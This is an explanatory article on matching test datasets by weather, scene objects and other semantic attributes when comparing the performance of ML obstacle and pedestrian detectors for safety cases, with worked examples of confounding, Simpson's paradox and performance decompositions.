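# Matching test datasets on weather, scene objects and other semantic attributes when comparing the performance of safety-critical machine learning components

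## What is being compared, and why a safety case needs it

Matching test datasets means making two collections of test data alike in weather, scene objects and other content before comparing how well a machine learning component performs on each. Safety engineers use such comparisons to isolate the effect of a single property. They may want to know whether a detector that works on simulated images works as well on real ones, or how far careless labelling of the training data degrades it. If the simulated images are also foggier than the real ones, nobody can tell from the difference in performance alone how much is due to fog and how much to simulation.

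A machine learning (ML) component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from data instead of rules written by its developers. To build one that recognises people on a railway track, developers collect images, label each one with the right answer, and let an algorithm adjust a model's parameters until its outputs fit the labels. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for the trained model together with the computing platform that runs it.

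Driverless trains show why a safety-critical function might need machine learning. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* that a driverless train on an open line has to detect obstacles itself, and that conventional automation alone cannot do this. They describe safe.trAIn, a German research project that set out to build a safety argument for an ML obstacle detector on a regional train. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, report in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that the railway industry still uses AI only for functions that are not safety-critical.

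### How testers score an ML component

A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary software can usually trace it to a place in the code and correct it. Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that this fails for a neural network, because nobody knows what its individual parameters mean and because it will always get some inputs wrong. Testers therefore judge it statistically, by running it on a test dataset, a set of inputs not used in its training whose correct answers they know, and summarising the results in a number.

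The obvious measure of an obstacle detector's performance is its miss rate, the share of obstacles that it fails to detect. In an invented example, a detector for a driverless train is tested on 1,000 real images with one obstacle in each, 800 in clear weather and 200 in fog. It misses 5% of the obstacles in clear weather and 20% in fog, which makes 40 misses in each kind of weather and an overall miss rate of 8%. Its developers also have 1,000 simulated images with one obstacle in each, 400 in clear weather and 600 in fog.

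Other components produce an outline instead of a yes or no. A track detector marks, for every pixel of a camera image, whether the pixel belongs to the track. Testers score such a mask by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and the true regions overlap, divided by the area that the two cover together. In pixels:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of track pixels the component marked correctly, FP is the number of pixels it wrongly marked as track, and FN is the number of track pixels it missed. A perfect mask scores 1, and a mask that misses the track entirely scores 0.

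Testers can average scores over a whole dataset in two ways, which sometimes give very different results. Suppose one image shows a nearby track, with 9,000 pixels marked correctly, 500 marked by mistake and 500 left out, for an IoU of 0.90. Another shows a distant track, with 30 pixels correct, 20 mistaken and 50 left out, for an IoU of 0.30. The average of the two scores is 0.60. Adding up the pixels of both images and dividing once gives 9,030 / 10,100, or about 0.89, because the nearby track accounts for nearly all the pixels.

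Public benchmarks usually pool the pixels. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, criticise this method for its bias towards large objects. In one collection of street scenes, they found a car whose front wheel alone covered around 600,000 pixels and another car that covered about 1,000. A train has to see obstacles while they are still far away and small, so the image-by-image mean suits it better. Scoring image by image also helps when comparing datasets, because it yields many separate measurements, which a test of statistical significance needs, while pooling yields only one.

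### Safety cases, operating conditions and semantic attributes

A safety case is the documented argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A good score on a test dataset is only a small part of one. Railway engineers grade safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously, and at the strictest grade the tolerable rate is below one failure in 100 million hours. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that the target accuracy for AI models is typically 80 to 99%. These figures are not directly comparable, because one counts failures per hour and the other errors per input, but a test on a few thousand images plainly cannot show that a system meets the strictest railway grade.

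*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same difficulty, that developers never specify a neural network's parameters themselves and cannot fully specify the world in which it will work. A cautious tester would need an impractically large number of samples to get a statistically reliable estimate of the system's behaviour. The paper therefore proposes gathering additional evidence by taking the known weaknesses of AI one at a time and showing that each is under control.

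All of this evidence refers to an operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions in which the system is meant to work. For automated driving, these include weather, place, time of day and kind of road. An ODD can also be very narrow. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite a camera system for inspecting welds whose ODD limits image brightness, image rotation to 30 degrees either way and workpiece shift to 5 millimetres.

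Engineers describe an ODD in terms of semantic attributes, the properties of a scene that a person can name, such as fog, time of day or a person on the track. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this kind of description from the distribution of the camera's pixel values, which is too large for anyone to specify in detail. A semantic description is coarser, but people can write it down and use it to count examples. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) uses 24,424 such descriptions, each of one simulated pedestrian. They include the pedestrian's distance from the vehicle, how much of the pedestrian was visible, how many pixels the pedestrian filled and which of the simulator's 3D models was used. A simulator can supply these descriptions with almost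 no extra work, but for photographs someone has to produce them.

Every comparison has one attribute under test, which is the property whose effect on performance the comparison is meant to measure. When the developers of the invented obstacle detector compare its performance on real and simulated images, the attribute under test is the origin of the image, and weather is one of the other attributes.

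### The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns

Schnitzer and colleagues call their method the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. They define a safety concern as an underlying issue specific to AI that may harm the safety of a system. A team of AI, safety and domain experts first uses the literature to list the concerns that apply to the system, and adds new ones as they come to light. The team breaks each concern down into measurable goals, and turns each goal into one or more requirements that can be verified with evidence. It then applies metrics to check each requirement. If one fails, the team takes corrective measures and checks again until the requirement is met. A table records each concern, the stage of development at which it arises, the requirement and the method that supplies the evidence.

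Their case study is the track detector of the safe.trAIn project, and the concern "lack of robustness" shows the whole chain. Stated generally, the concern is that a model may become unreliable when operating conditions change. For a train the relevant changes include sensor noise, poor light, dust or droplets on the lens, bad weather and partly hidden objects. The case study derives three goals:

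- an argument that attacks with deliberately manipulated images are irrelevant to this system, since the project's risk analysis put their likelihood at negligibly small;
- sufficient robustness against the adverse conditions named in the ODD;
- a search for conditions that nobody had thought of, with no unknown weakness found.

The goal about ODD conditions leads to a machine-checkable requirement. For every condition on the list, the detector must reach a threshold score on a dataset showing that condition. The team sets each threshold beforehand, based on how likely and how severe the condition is. Real images of every condition are scarce, so the developers alter existing ones, for example by changing brightness and contrast to imitate different lighting. The evidence is the measured score for each condition alongside its threshold.

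That requirement concerns one dataset at a time, but two others in the case study compare performance. Under the concern "inaccurate data labels", a model trained on accurate labels and the same model trained on inaccurate ones may differ in performance by no more than a set tolerance when both are tested on the same accurately labelled data. Under "problems with synthetic data", a set tolerance also limits the difference between the detector's mean IoU on real images and on simulated images. Schnitzer and colleagues do not say which of the two kinds of mean they intend. The team has to use its judgement to set the tolerance, usually written ε, before the test.

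Both requirements depend on a condition stated only in a two-sentence remark at the end of the case study. Whenever a requirement concerns a difference in performance caused by one attribute, the datasets must be "similar in terms of other semantic attributes". The examples given are the proportion of images with certain weather and the objects on the rail. The datasets must also contain enough data points for statistically significant results, so that chance alone would rarely produce a difference of the size observed. Schnitzer and colleagues do not say how to make datasets similar, how similar they must be, or how many data points are needed, so a team that wants to use either requirement must work these out for itself.

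### What matching means

Statisticians faced the same problem long before engineers had image datasets. A medical researcher who cannot assign patients to a treatment at random has to find treated and untreated groups that are alike in age, illness and whatever else affects the outcome. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, describes the aim as approximating a randomised experiment as closely as possible, with similar distributions of these background properties in both groups. Individual patients need not match exactly. *New multivariate tests for assessing covariate balance in matched observational studies* (2016) notes that exact matches are usually out of reach when many properties matter, and that a randomised experiment does not produce identical groups either.

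Two test datasets match when every combination of the relevant semantic attributes, excluding the attribute under test, makes up the same share of both. An attribute is relevant if it affects the component's performance. If p_A(k) and p_B(k) are the shares of datasets A and B that show combination k, such as "fog, night, person on the track", then matching requires that p_A(k) = p_B(k) for every k, or in practice that the two are close.

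Matching datasets must agree on combinations of attributes, as well as on each attribute separately. Suppose two datasets of 1,000 images each contain 200 foggy images and 200 night images. In the first, all the foggy images were taken at night, and in the second, they were all taken by day. The totals for each attribute agree, but only the first dataset contains fog at night, where a detector may well perform worse than in fog or darkness alone. The definition doesn't depend on size, so a dataset of 1,000 images can match one of 5,000, although the smaller one will give a less precise score.

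Under the definition, both datasets must have the same mix of weather, but the mix need not contain equal amounts of each kind. Some possible pairs of datasets for the invented obstacle detector illustrate this.

| Real images (clear / fog) | Simulated images (clear / fog) | Matched on weather? | Do both cover fog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 40% / 60% | No | Yes |
| 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | Yes | Yes |
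| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | Yes | No |

Developers often check a dataset for class balance, which means equal numbers of examples of each thing the component has to tell apart. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a dataset with balanced classes can still be lopsided in features such as environmental conditions. For example, a set with 500 images of people and 500 of fallen trees has balanced classes even if every person stands in sunshine and every tree lies in fog. Datasets can also match each other without being balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure in which 93.6% of the patients in the training data were men. A second dataset with the same percentage of men would match the first on sex, but developers would still learn very little about women from the two datasets.

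To cover the ODD, each dataset should by itself contain every kind of condition in which the system is meant to work. For a vehicle that will drive at all hours, for example, Hawkins and colleagues say developers should gather data in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads with headlights and under urban street lighting. In the table, the last pair is matched but does not cover the ODD, while the first pair covers fog but is not matched.

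Test datasets that cover the same classes can still give different accuracies for the same classifier, as an example from Wiesbrock shows. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Wiesbrock wants test data in the proportions that the system will meet in use, which for cats and dogs in Germany gives 90.7%. A claim about performance in service needs those proportions, but a comparison only needs the same proportions in both datasets. If both testers had used 500 of each animal, both would have expected 90%, even though that figure is wrong for Germany.

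A tester may have good reason to depart from the proportions of everyday operation. Abrecht and colleagues observe that random sampling from the operating domain is not always suitable for evaluating how a specific aspect influences performance. On a line where fog is rare, a random sample of 1,000 images might contain a dozen foggy ones, too few to show whether the detector copes with real fog as it does with simulated fog. Putting 300 foggy images into each dataset keeps the two matched and gives the tester enough foggy images to make that comparison.

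## How differences in weather and scene content distort a comparison

In the obstacle detector example, the simulated images are foggier than the real ones, and the detector performs worse in fog. Weather is therefore a confounder, an attribute that affects performance and is distributed differently in the two datasets, so that people mistake its effect for that of the attribute under test. A confounder can make simulation appear to change performance when it doesn't, or hide a change that simulation does cause.

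### Two comparisons that go wrong

Suppose simulation makes no difference to the detector, which misses 5% of obstacles in clear weather and 20% in fog, whether the images are real or simulated.

| | Real images | Real obstacles missed | Simulated images | Simulated obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 40 (5%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| Fog | 200 | 40 (20%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

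The overall miss rate is 6 points higher on the simulated images, entirely because they contain more fog. A developer who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the simulator makes obstacles too hard to see, and might change software that already works well.

Suppose instead that the simulated images are too easy. The detector misses 5% and 20% of the real obstacles, as before, but only 2% and 12% of the simulated ones.

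| | Real images | Real obstacles missed | Simulated images | Simulated obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 40 (5%) | 400 | 8 (2%) |
| Fog | 200 | 40 (20%) | 600 | 72 (12%) |
| All | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 1,000 | 80 (8%) |

Both datasets now give 8%, so the developers would probably decide that the simulator is realistic. This is the more dangerous mistake, because they might use simulated fog in place of real fog, which they rarely get to photograph. They would then expect 120 misses for every 1,000 obstacles in fog, when the real number is 200.

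Slightly more fog in the simulated dataset would turn the tie at 8% into a reversal. If the dataset had 300 clear images and 700 foggy ones, the detector would miss 6 + 84 = 90 obstacles, or 9%. Simulation would then look harder than reality overall, although it is easier in both clear weather and fog. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

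The paradox arises because an overall miss rate is an average of the miss rates in each kind of weather, weighted by the dataset's mix of weather, and the two datasets have different mixes. If the mixes were the same, the overall difference would be a weighted average of the differences in clear weather (−3 points) and fog (−8 points), so it would lie between them. Matching the datasets on weather therefore prevents this kind of reversal between the overall result and the results for each weather type.

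### Splitting a difference into two parts

Developers who know the weather in each image can calculate how much of a raw difference comes from the mix. Let p_R(k) and p_S(k) be the shares of real and simulated images that show scenes of kind k, and let m_R(k) and m_S(k) be the detector's miss rates on those scenes. The overall miss rates, summed over all kinds of scene, are:

M_R = Σ p_R(k) m_R(k)

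M_S = Σ p_S(k) m_S(k)

The link between them is Σ p_R(k) m_S(k), the miss rate that the detector would have on simulated images if these had the real mix of weather. Subtracting this quantity from M_S − M_R and adding it back gives:

M_S − M_R = Σ [p_S(k) − p_R(k)] m_S(k) + Σ p_R(k) [m_S(k) − m_R(k)]

The first sum is the part of the raw difference due to the mix of scenes, and the second is the part due to performance on similar scenes. When the datasets match, p_S(k) − p_R(k) is zero for every k, so the first sum is zero and the raw difference is due entirely to performance.

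With the real mix of weather, images from the simulator that makes things too easy would give a miss rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. The mix part is therefore 8 − 4 = +4 points and the performance part is 4 − 8 = −4 points, which add up to the misleading zero. For the simulator that makes no difference, the same calculation gives 8%, so the mix part is +6 points and the performance part is zero.

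Economists have used a split of this kind, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, since two papers introduced it in 1973. For example, it can estimate how much of a pay gap between two groups comes from differences in experience and how much from different pay for the same experience. Feng and colleagues (2024) connect it to machine learning in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*.

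The split depends on whether the miss rates or the weather is changed first. The formula above starts from the real images and swaps in the simulated miss rates first, which takes the total from 8% to 4%. Changing the weather then takes it back to 8%. If the weather changes first, the total rises from 8% to 14%, and swapping in the simulated miss rates returns it to 8%. The mix part is then +6 points instead of +4, and the performance part is −6 instead of −4.

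The answers differ because the simulated images are easier by 3 points in clear weather but by 8 points in fog, and a foggier mix gives the 8 more weight. If the gap were the same in all weather, the order would not matter. Both answers are correct, since −4 is the gap in the real dataset's weather and −6 is the gap in the simulated dataset's weather. But a team with a tolerance of 5 points would accept the simulator on one calculation and reject it on the other, so it has to choose the weights before it sees the results. It should also report the gap for each kind of weather, because an average of −4 does not show that the gap in fog is twice as large.

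### Why more data of the same mix does not help

Collecting more images makes a miss rate more precise, but it does not remove the confounding if the new images have the same mix of weather as the old ones. In the case where simulation makes no difference, 1,000 images in each dataset give a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3 to 8.7 points for the 6-point gap. With 100,000 images in each, the interval narrows to about 5.7 to 6.3. Both intervals exclude the true effect of simulation, which is zero, and the narrower one looks more convincing. A larger test would likewise make the developers more confident in the false tie at 8%.

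A significance test doesn't protect against these distortions, because it only accounts for chance. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), who tested pedestrian detectors on 194,909 people in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, warn that even trivial differences become statistically significant in datasets of this size, so they also report how large each difference is. Reporting the size is good practice, but it doesn't remove a confounder either, because fog could still be the cause of a 6-point gap.

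### Evidence from pedestrian detection

Researchers who study whether pedestrian detectors miss some groups of people more than others have the same problem with real data. They compare detection by age, sex or skin tone, and possible confounders include lighting, the person's size in the image and occlusion, where something hides part of the person.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four street datasets. They labelled 19,524 people in the images as adults and 591 as children. These are the average miss rates of the eight detectors:

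| | Adults | Children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 21.7% | 43.8% | 22.1 points |
| Night | 41.9% | 68.5% | 26.6 points |
| All images | 26.9% | 46.6% | 19.7 points |

The overall gap in miss rates between children and adults is smaller than both the daytime gap and the nighttime gap, which could not happen if both groups had the same mix of day and night images. The miss rates imply that about 26% of the adults but only about 12% of the children appeared in night images, where the detectors miss a larger share of both groups. If the children had the same mix as the adults, the overall gap would be about 23 points, so the difference in mix hid 3 or 4 points of the children's disadvantage. Li and colleagues later revised the paper under the title *Bias Behind the Wheel*, and the overall gap is still the smallest there, at 20.14 points compared with 22.45 by day and 25.48 at night.

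In the revised paper, Li and colleagues also checked whether the small number of children had affected the result. They kept all the children and randomly reduced the adults to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their original number. For one detector, Faster R-CNN, the gap stayed between 20.7 and 20.9 points throughout. This is good evidence that the number of adults did not produce the gap. The check doesn't show whether lighting did, because a random sample of the adults has about the same share of night images as the full set.

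Lighting affects the comparison between women and men differently. In the original paper, the detectors missed 24.3% of women and 23.2% of men overall, a difference that was not statistically significant. There was almost no gap by day, but at night they missed 40.1% of women and 36.6% of men. Matching the two groups on lighting would still leave a small average gap, and the larger gap at night appears only when results for day and night are reported separately.

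The original paper reported a skin-tone gap of 7.5 points, most of it from two detectors that each missed darker-skinned people about 30 points more often. In the revised results, the average gap is below 1 point at each of three levels of image contrast, so the original figure is poor evidence of a skin-tone effect.

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) examined skin tone in one of the same datasets, using 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people who appeared large in the image. It measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds people and falls when it raises false alarms. When a detection counted as correct only if its box had an IoU of at least 0.75 with the true box, eight models scored an average of 67.1 on lighter-skinned people and 55.9 on darker-skinned people. Excluding everyone who was partly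 hidden raised the scores to 74.6 and 62.1 and widened the gap from 11.2 to 12.5 points, so occlusion evidently did not explain it. With a looser IoU threshold of 0.5, the scores on the full set were 92.0 and 91.4. The models therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

To check whether time of day explained the gap, Wilson and colleagues used another model, which scored 59.8 on lighter-skinned people and 53.5 on darker-skinned people at the stricter threshold. In daytime images alone it scored 63.9 and 58.4, so the gap shrank only from 6.3 to 5.5 points. At night the gap reversed, but the night images contained just 15 darker-skinned people. Time of day was unlikely to explain much, because night images contained similar shares of the lighter-skinned (19%) and darker-skinned (17%) people, and an attribute spread this evenly can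 hardly distort a comparison. The small size of the test set is a bigger weakness. The researchers estimate that a model's score on the darker-skinned group could be off by 17 points. All eight models were tested on the same 100 people, so their agreement does little to reduce this uncertainty, although the researchers saw the same pattern in their larger training set.

*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) reports a comparison that reversed when the scene content changed. The researchers ran one detector on FACET, a set of 32,000 images in which reviewers had graded people's apparent skin tone on a ten-step scale. The detector did best with the lightest skin and worst with the darkest. It still generally did better with lighter skin when the researchers equalized the groups at 1,000 images per tone. But when they kept only the images in which everyone had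 the same skin tone, the detector did better with darker skin on every measure except its confidence in correct detections. They suspect that a detector's performance on one person depends on who else is in the picture. The cause is unclear, however, because the filter may well have changed other things, such as the number of people in each image.

Pathiraja and colleagues could not separate these factors using photographs, so they used the CARLA driving simulator. Each run produced about 1,000 images with one type of pedestrian and one level of fog. Sex and skin tone made little difference in the simulator, although its limited catalogue provided only one pedestrian model for each skin tone. Small body size did matter. The largest gap between body sizes in average recall, a measure of how many of the people the detector finds, was 9.45 points without fog but 3.24 points with fog at 75% of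 its maximum. The result of comparing adults with children will therefore depend on the weather, even if both groups are tested in the same conditions.

Size is harder to control for than weather when comparing how well detectors find children and adults, because children are small and detectors have trouble with small objects. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) tried to separate age from size by using only people near the camera and mostly in full view. Of 33 older detection methods, 27 still missed children more often than adults, and the average miss rate across all 33 was 1.3 times as high for children. However, only about 40 of the 589 people were children, and a child near the camera is still shorter than an adult beside them. In *Age Should Not Matter*, Kogure and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of size more directly by changing the size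 of the images given to a detector. The detector did especially badly with children when the images were small, and they concluded that the size of people in the image is one of the main reasons for the age gap. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would have been a stronger test.

That stronger test would also measure something different. If detectors miss children because children are small, matching on height removes from the comparison part of the danger to children that a safety engineer wants to measure. Matching on distance from the camera avoids this problem, because being a child does not put a person farther away.

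Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors were more likely to miss people who had their legs together or their elbows straight, or who stood side-on to the camera. Differences in size do not seem to explain this, because the disparities kept the same direction when the researchers repeated the analysis using only people at least 110 pixels tall, about half of the total. Heights still vary within that half, so this is a rough control.

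A performance gap can grow, shrink, reverse or stay much the same once researchers control for scene content, and nobody can tell beforehand which will happen. In one dataset, Gannamaneni and colleagues found that matching scene content cut one simulated pedestrian's IoU deficit from 0.163 to 0.009 but left another's much the same.

### Attributing a difference to several causes at once

Most of these studies control for one attribute at a time, but the Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* points out that a low score can also come from a combination of attributes, such as location, contrast and occlusion. Machine learning researchers have extended the two-part split to more complicated cases, mostly to find out why a model performs worse in use than in testing.

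*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai et al., 2023) compares performance on a shared distribution, made up of the kinds of input that both datasets contain, which avoids having to choose between the two datasets' mixes. For the obstacle detector, the shared mix could be 60% clear weather and 40% fog. Moving from the real mix to the shared one raises the miss rate on real images from 8% to 11%. Switching to simulated images with the shared mix lowers it to 6%, and moving to the simulated mix raises it to 8%. Only the 5-point drop is due to performance on like scenes. A shared distribution is particularly useful when one dataset contains scenes that the other lacks. If only the simulated images included snow, for example, there would be no miss rate on real snow to put into the two-part formula.

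*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), by Zhang and colleagues, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method calculates the effect of each change in every order in which the changes could happen, then averages the results. For the simulator that makes things too easy, the mix part is +4 points in one order and +6 in the other, so its Shapley value is +5, and the performance part's is −5. Three changes give six orders to average, and five give 120. Zhang and colleagues stress that some shifts in the data have no effect on a model and that others improve its performance, so a small overall change may result from large ones that cancel out.

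Their method requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, and engineers may not know enough to draw one correctly. Feng and colleagues' method does not need a causal graph. It first splits the overall difference into a part due to the mix and a part due to performance, then estimates how much each variable contributes to each part. For a train, this could separate the effect of more fog from that of more night scenes, and indicate whether the simulator is less realistic in fog or at night.

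All of these methods can make a comparison fairer using data the team already has, but none can correct for an attribute that nobody recorded. If the simulated obstacles were also closer to the train than the real ones, some of the −4 points would be due to distance, and the formula would still include them in the effect of simulation.

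## Choosing which attributes to match and recording them

A team has to decide which attributes to record before it collects or tags its images. For the obstacle detector, it could proceed as follows:

1. List the attributes that the ODD and a hazard checklist suggest.
2. Keep those that plausibly affect performance and could differ between the datasets.
3. Remove those that are consequences of the attribute under test.
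4. Write down the final list, with the possible values of each attribute and the way of recording it, before anyone sees the test results.

Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* proposes a similar way to check a single dataset. The method starts with a plain-language description of the ODD, breaks it into dimensions such as road type and weather, and then checks whether the dataset has enough examples of each scenario. The proposal is a plan for doctoral research, with trials on public driving datasets still to come. Comparing performance on two datasets also requires checking the datasets against each other.

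### Listing the candidates

A railway project's safety documents may already contain part of the list. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, points out that standards such as EN 50126 and IEC 61508 require engineers to identify a system's environmental and operating conditions. An ODD taxonomy, a structured list of the kinds of condition an ODD can include, helps to fill the gaps.

The reference for road vehicles is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). Railways have no equivalent standard, so *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024) adapts the road taxonomy to trains.

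| | Road taxonomy | Main changes for rail |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, road layout, junctions, structures | Adds stations, rail and track-bed types, parallel tracks, accidents |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particulates, illumination, connectivity | Adds hail, temperature, humidity and train control systems |
| Dynamic elements | The vehicle itself and other traffic | Adds animals, wagons and the make-up of the train |
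| Operational conditions | No such category | Adds tasks such as shunting and passenger service |

Both taxonomies give thresholds as well as names. Rain is light below 2.5 mm per hour and heavy from 7.6 mm, snowfall is heavy when it cuts visibility below 500 metres, and it is day above 2,000 lux and night below 1 lux. Without shared thresholds, the people who label the photographs and the people who set up the simulator may mean different things by "heavy rain". The rail taxonomy does not list combinations of weather conditions, although Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon say developers must consider them.

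*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) argues that "ODD taxonomy" is a misnomer, because such taxonomies describe the world in general rather than the conditions one system can handle. In practice, the taxonomy supplies the attributes to match, and the ODD limits their values, sometimes to only one. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tested a shunting locomotive on one route through a Munich yard, under a clear sky, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Two datasets from an ODD that narrow cannot differ in weather, so there is no need to match them on it.

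A taxonomy can still leave out ways a camera image goes wrong, which hazard checklists are better at finding. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) describes CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 entries. Its developers split a general model of a computer vision system into parts, listed the parameters of each part, and combined every parameter with guide words such as "more", "faster" and "before". Experts then worked out what each combination could mean in practice. For example, "more" applied to the strength of a lamp could mean glare.

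The checklist covers computer vision in general, so a team has to drop the many entries that don't apply to its task. Zendel tried it on stereo vision, which estimates distance using images from two cameras. The algorithms made more errors in image areas marked as difficult using the checklist than in control areas. This is good evidence that the entries describe real difficulties, though an obstacle detector may be sensitive to different ones.

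### Cutting the list down and fixing it

The team only needs to keep possible confounders on the list, meaning attributes that could both differ between the datasets and affect the detector's performance. It can drop the day of the week, which hardly affects a detector, and track gauge, which can't differ if the train only runs on standard gauge. If an attribute affects performance but is already balanced, the team should still keep it on the list, because discarding images to balance the weather could unbalance that attribute.

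The team also has to decide how finely to divide each attribute. *FogDrive* (2026), which describes a set of simulated driving scenes with graded fog, shows that the right level of detail depends on the component. A detector trained on clear images found 56% of objects in light fog, 44% in moderate fog and 25% in dense fog, while one trained on foggy images found 64%, 67% and 59%. Recording only whether there was fog would be risky when testing the first detector, because one dataset could have mostly light fog and the other mostly dense fog. That difference would affect the second detector's results much less.

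The team can use published studies, expert opinion and a separate set of development images to judge whether an attribute affects performance, without looking at the test results. It can also safely count how often each attribute occurs in the test datasets, because the counts contain no information about performance. But once the team has seen the results, its choice of attributes is no longer neutral. Ten optional attributes allow 1,024 lists, and somebody who tries enough of them will probably find one that brings the performance difference below the tolerance.

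### Attributes to leave alone

Some attributes affect performance and differ between the datasets, yet matching them would spoil the comparison. Small cause-and-effect diagrams, in which an arrow means "affects", help to identify them. In the comparison of real and simulated images, fog belongs to this diagram:

origin of image ← choice of scenes → fog → misses

Simulation and fog are linked only because the developers chose to simulate more foggy scenes. Matching on fog removes this accidental link.

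Now suppose the team wants to know how much worse the detector performs at night than by day:

night → dark image → misses

Darkness is one of the ways in which night causes misses, so matching on brightness removes part of the effect that the team wants to measure. With invented figures:

| | Day images | Missed by day | Night images | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 900 | 36 (4%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
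| Dark | 100 | 20 (20%) | 800 | 176 (22%) |
| All | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) | 1,000 | 186 (18.6%) |

Night raises the miss rate by 13 points. If the team matches the datasets so that half the images in each are bright, the miss rates become 12% and 13.5%, a gap of 1.5 points. Using the smaller figure in a safety case would badly understate the danger of running at night.

The 13 points are the total effect of night. The 1.5 points are its direct effect, which is how much worse the detector would do at night if day and night images were equally bright. An engineer choosing between a more sensitive camera and more training data might want to know the direct effect, but direct effects are harder to estimate. Daytime images are seldom dark unless the train is in a tunnel or under storm clouds, so matching on brightness may compare ordinary nights with stormy days.

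The same distinction applies to matching children and adults on height, and to fog. A team comparing fog with clear weather should not match on visibility, because fog harms performance by reducing visibility, but a team comparing real with simulated fog should match on the visibility in the scene, because it shows how dense the fog is.

Whether to match an attribute therefore depends on the comparison:

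| Comparison | Match on | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated with real | Weather, time of day, obstacle type, distance | Brightness, contrast and blur of the image |
| Night with day | Weather, obstacle type, distance | Brightness, glare from lamps |
| Fog with clear weather | Time of day, obstacle type, distance | Visibility, contrast |
| Children with adults | Weather, lighting, distance | Height in pixels |

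Image measurements such as contrast need particular care because they are often recorded alongside scene attributes. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) describe operating conditions by weather, type of scene, time of day and image contrast, all of which help to predict when a detector will fail. In a comparison of real and simulated images, however, a difference in contrast may be a fault of the simulator, and matching on contrast would hide it.

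Selecting only the objects that the detector found causes a different problem. Testers may do this when they score the overlap between predicted and true boxes, since a missed object has no predicted box. The diagram has two arrows that meet:

origin of image → detected ← distance of obstacle

Suppose the real and simulated datasets each contain 100 near and 100 far obstacles, and that in both datasets detected obstacles have an average IoU of 0.8 when near and 0.5 when far. The detector finds every near obstacle, but only 80 of the far ones in real images and 20 in simulated images. The average IoU of the detected obstacles is 0.67 on real images and 0.75 on simulated ones, so the simulated images look easier, even though the detector misses four times as many obstacles in them. Although the full datasets match on distance, 44% of the detected obstacles are far away in the real images and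 only 17% in the simulated ones. Giving every missed obstacle an IoU of 0 keeps the datasets matched and lowers the average to 0.60 on real images and 0.45 on simulated ones.

### Sources of attribute records

A simulator log is the most reliable record of the weather and objects in a scene, because it contains the settings the simulator used to create them. Labels derived from the log or from simulated sensors can still be wrong. *FogDrive* checked its labels on 8,096 images against a separate simulator output that gives the true class of every pixel, and set the pass thresholds before seeing any results.

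Photographs need another source of attribute labels, such as human annotators, who can judge what is visible in an image but are slow and sometimes disagree. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) had three people independently label each of 503,875 images on 13 criteria. It accepted a label if at least two people agreed, and otherwise marked the attribute as unknown or excluded it.

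Weather stations and maps are cheaper. If each photograph has a time and a position, a program can look up the rainfall, the height of the sun, or whether the train was in a tunnel. But the nearest station may be several kilometres away and miss local fog, which is often patchy. Maps can be too coarse. The locomotive that Schäfer and Cichon tested used a map with only 27 points for 1.5 km of track, and it stopped for objects on the neighbouring track because the map put its own track in the wrong place. A program that used such a map to tag obstacles as "on the track" or "beside the track" would mislabel them for the same reason.

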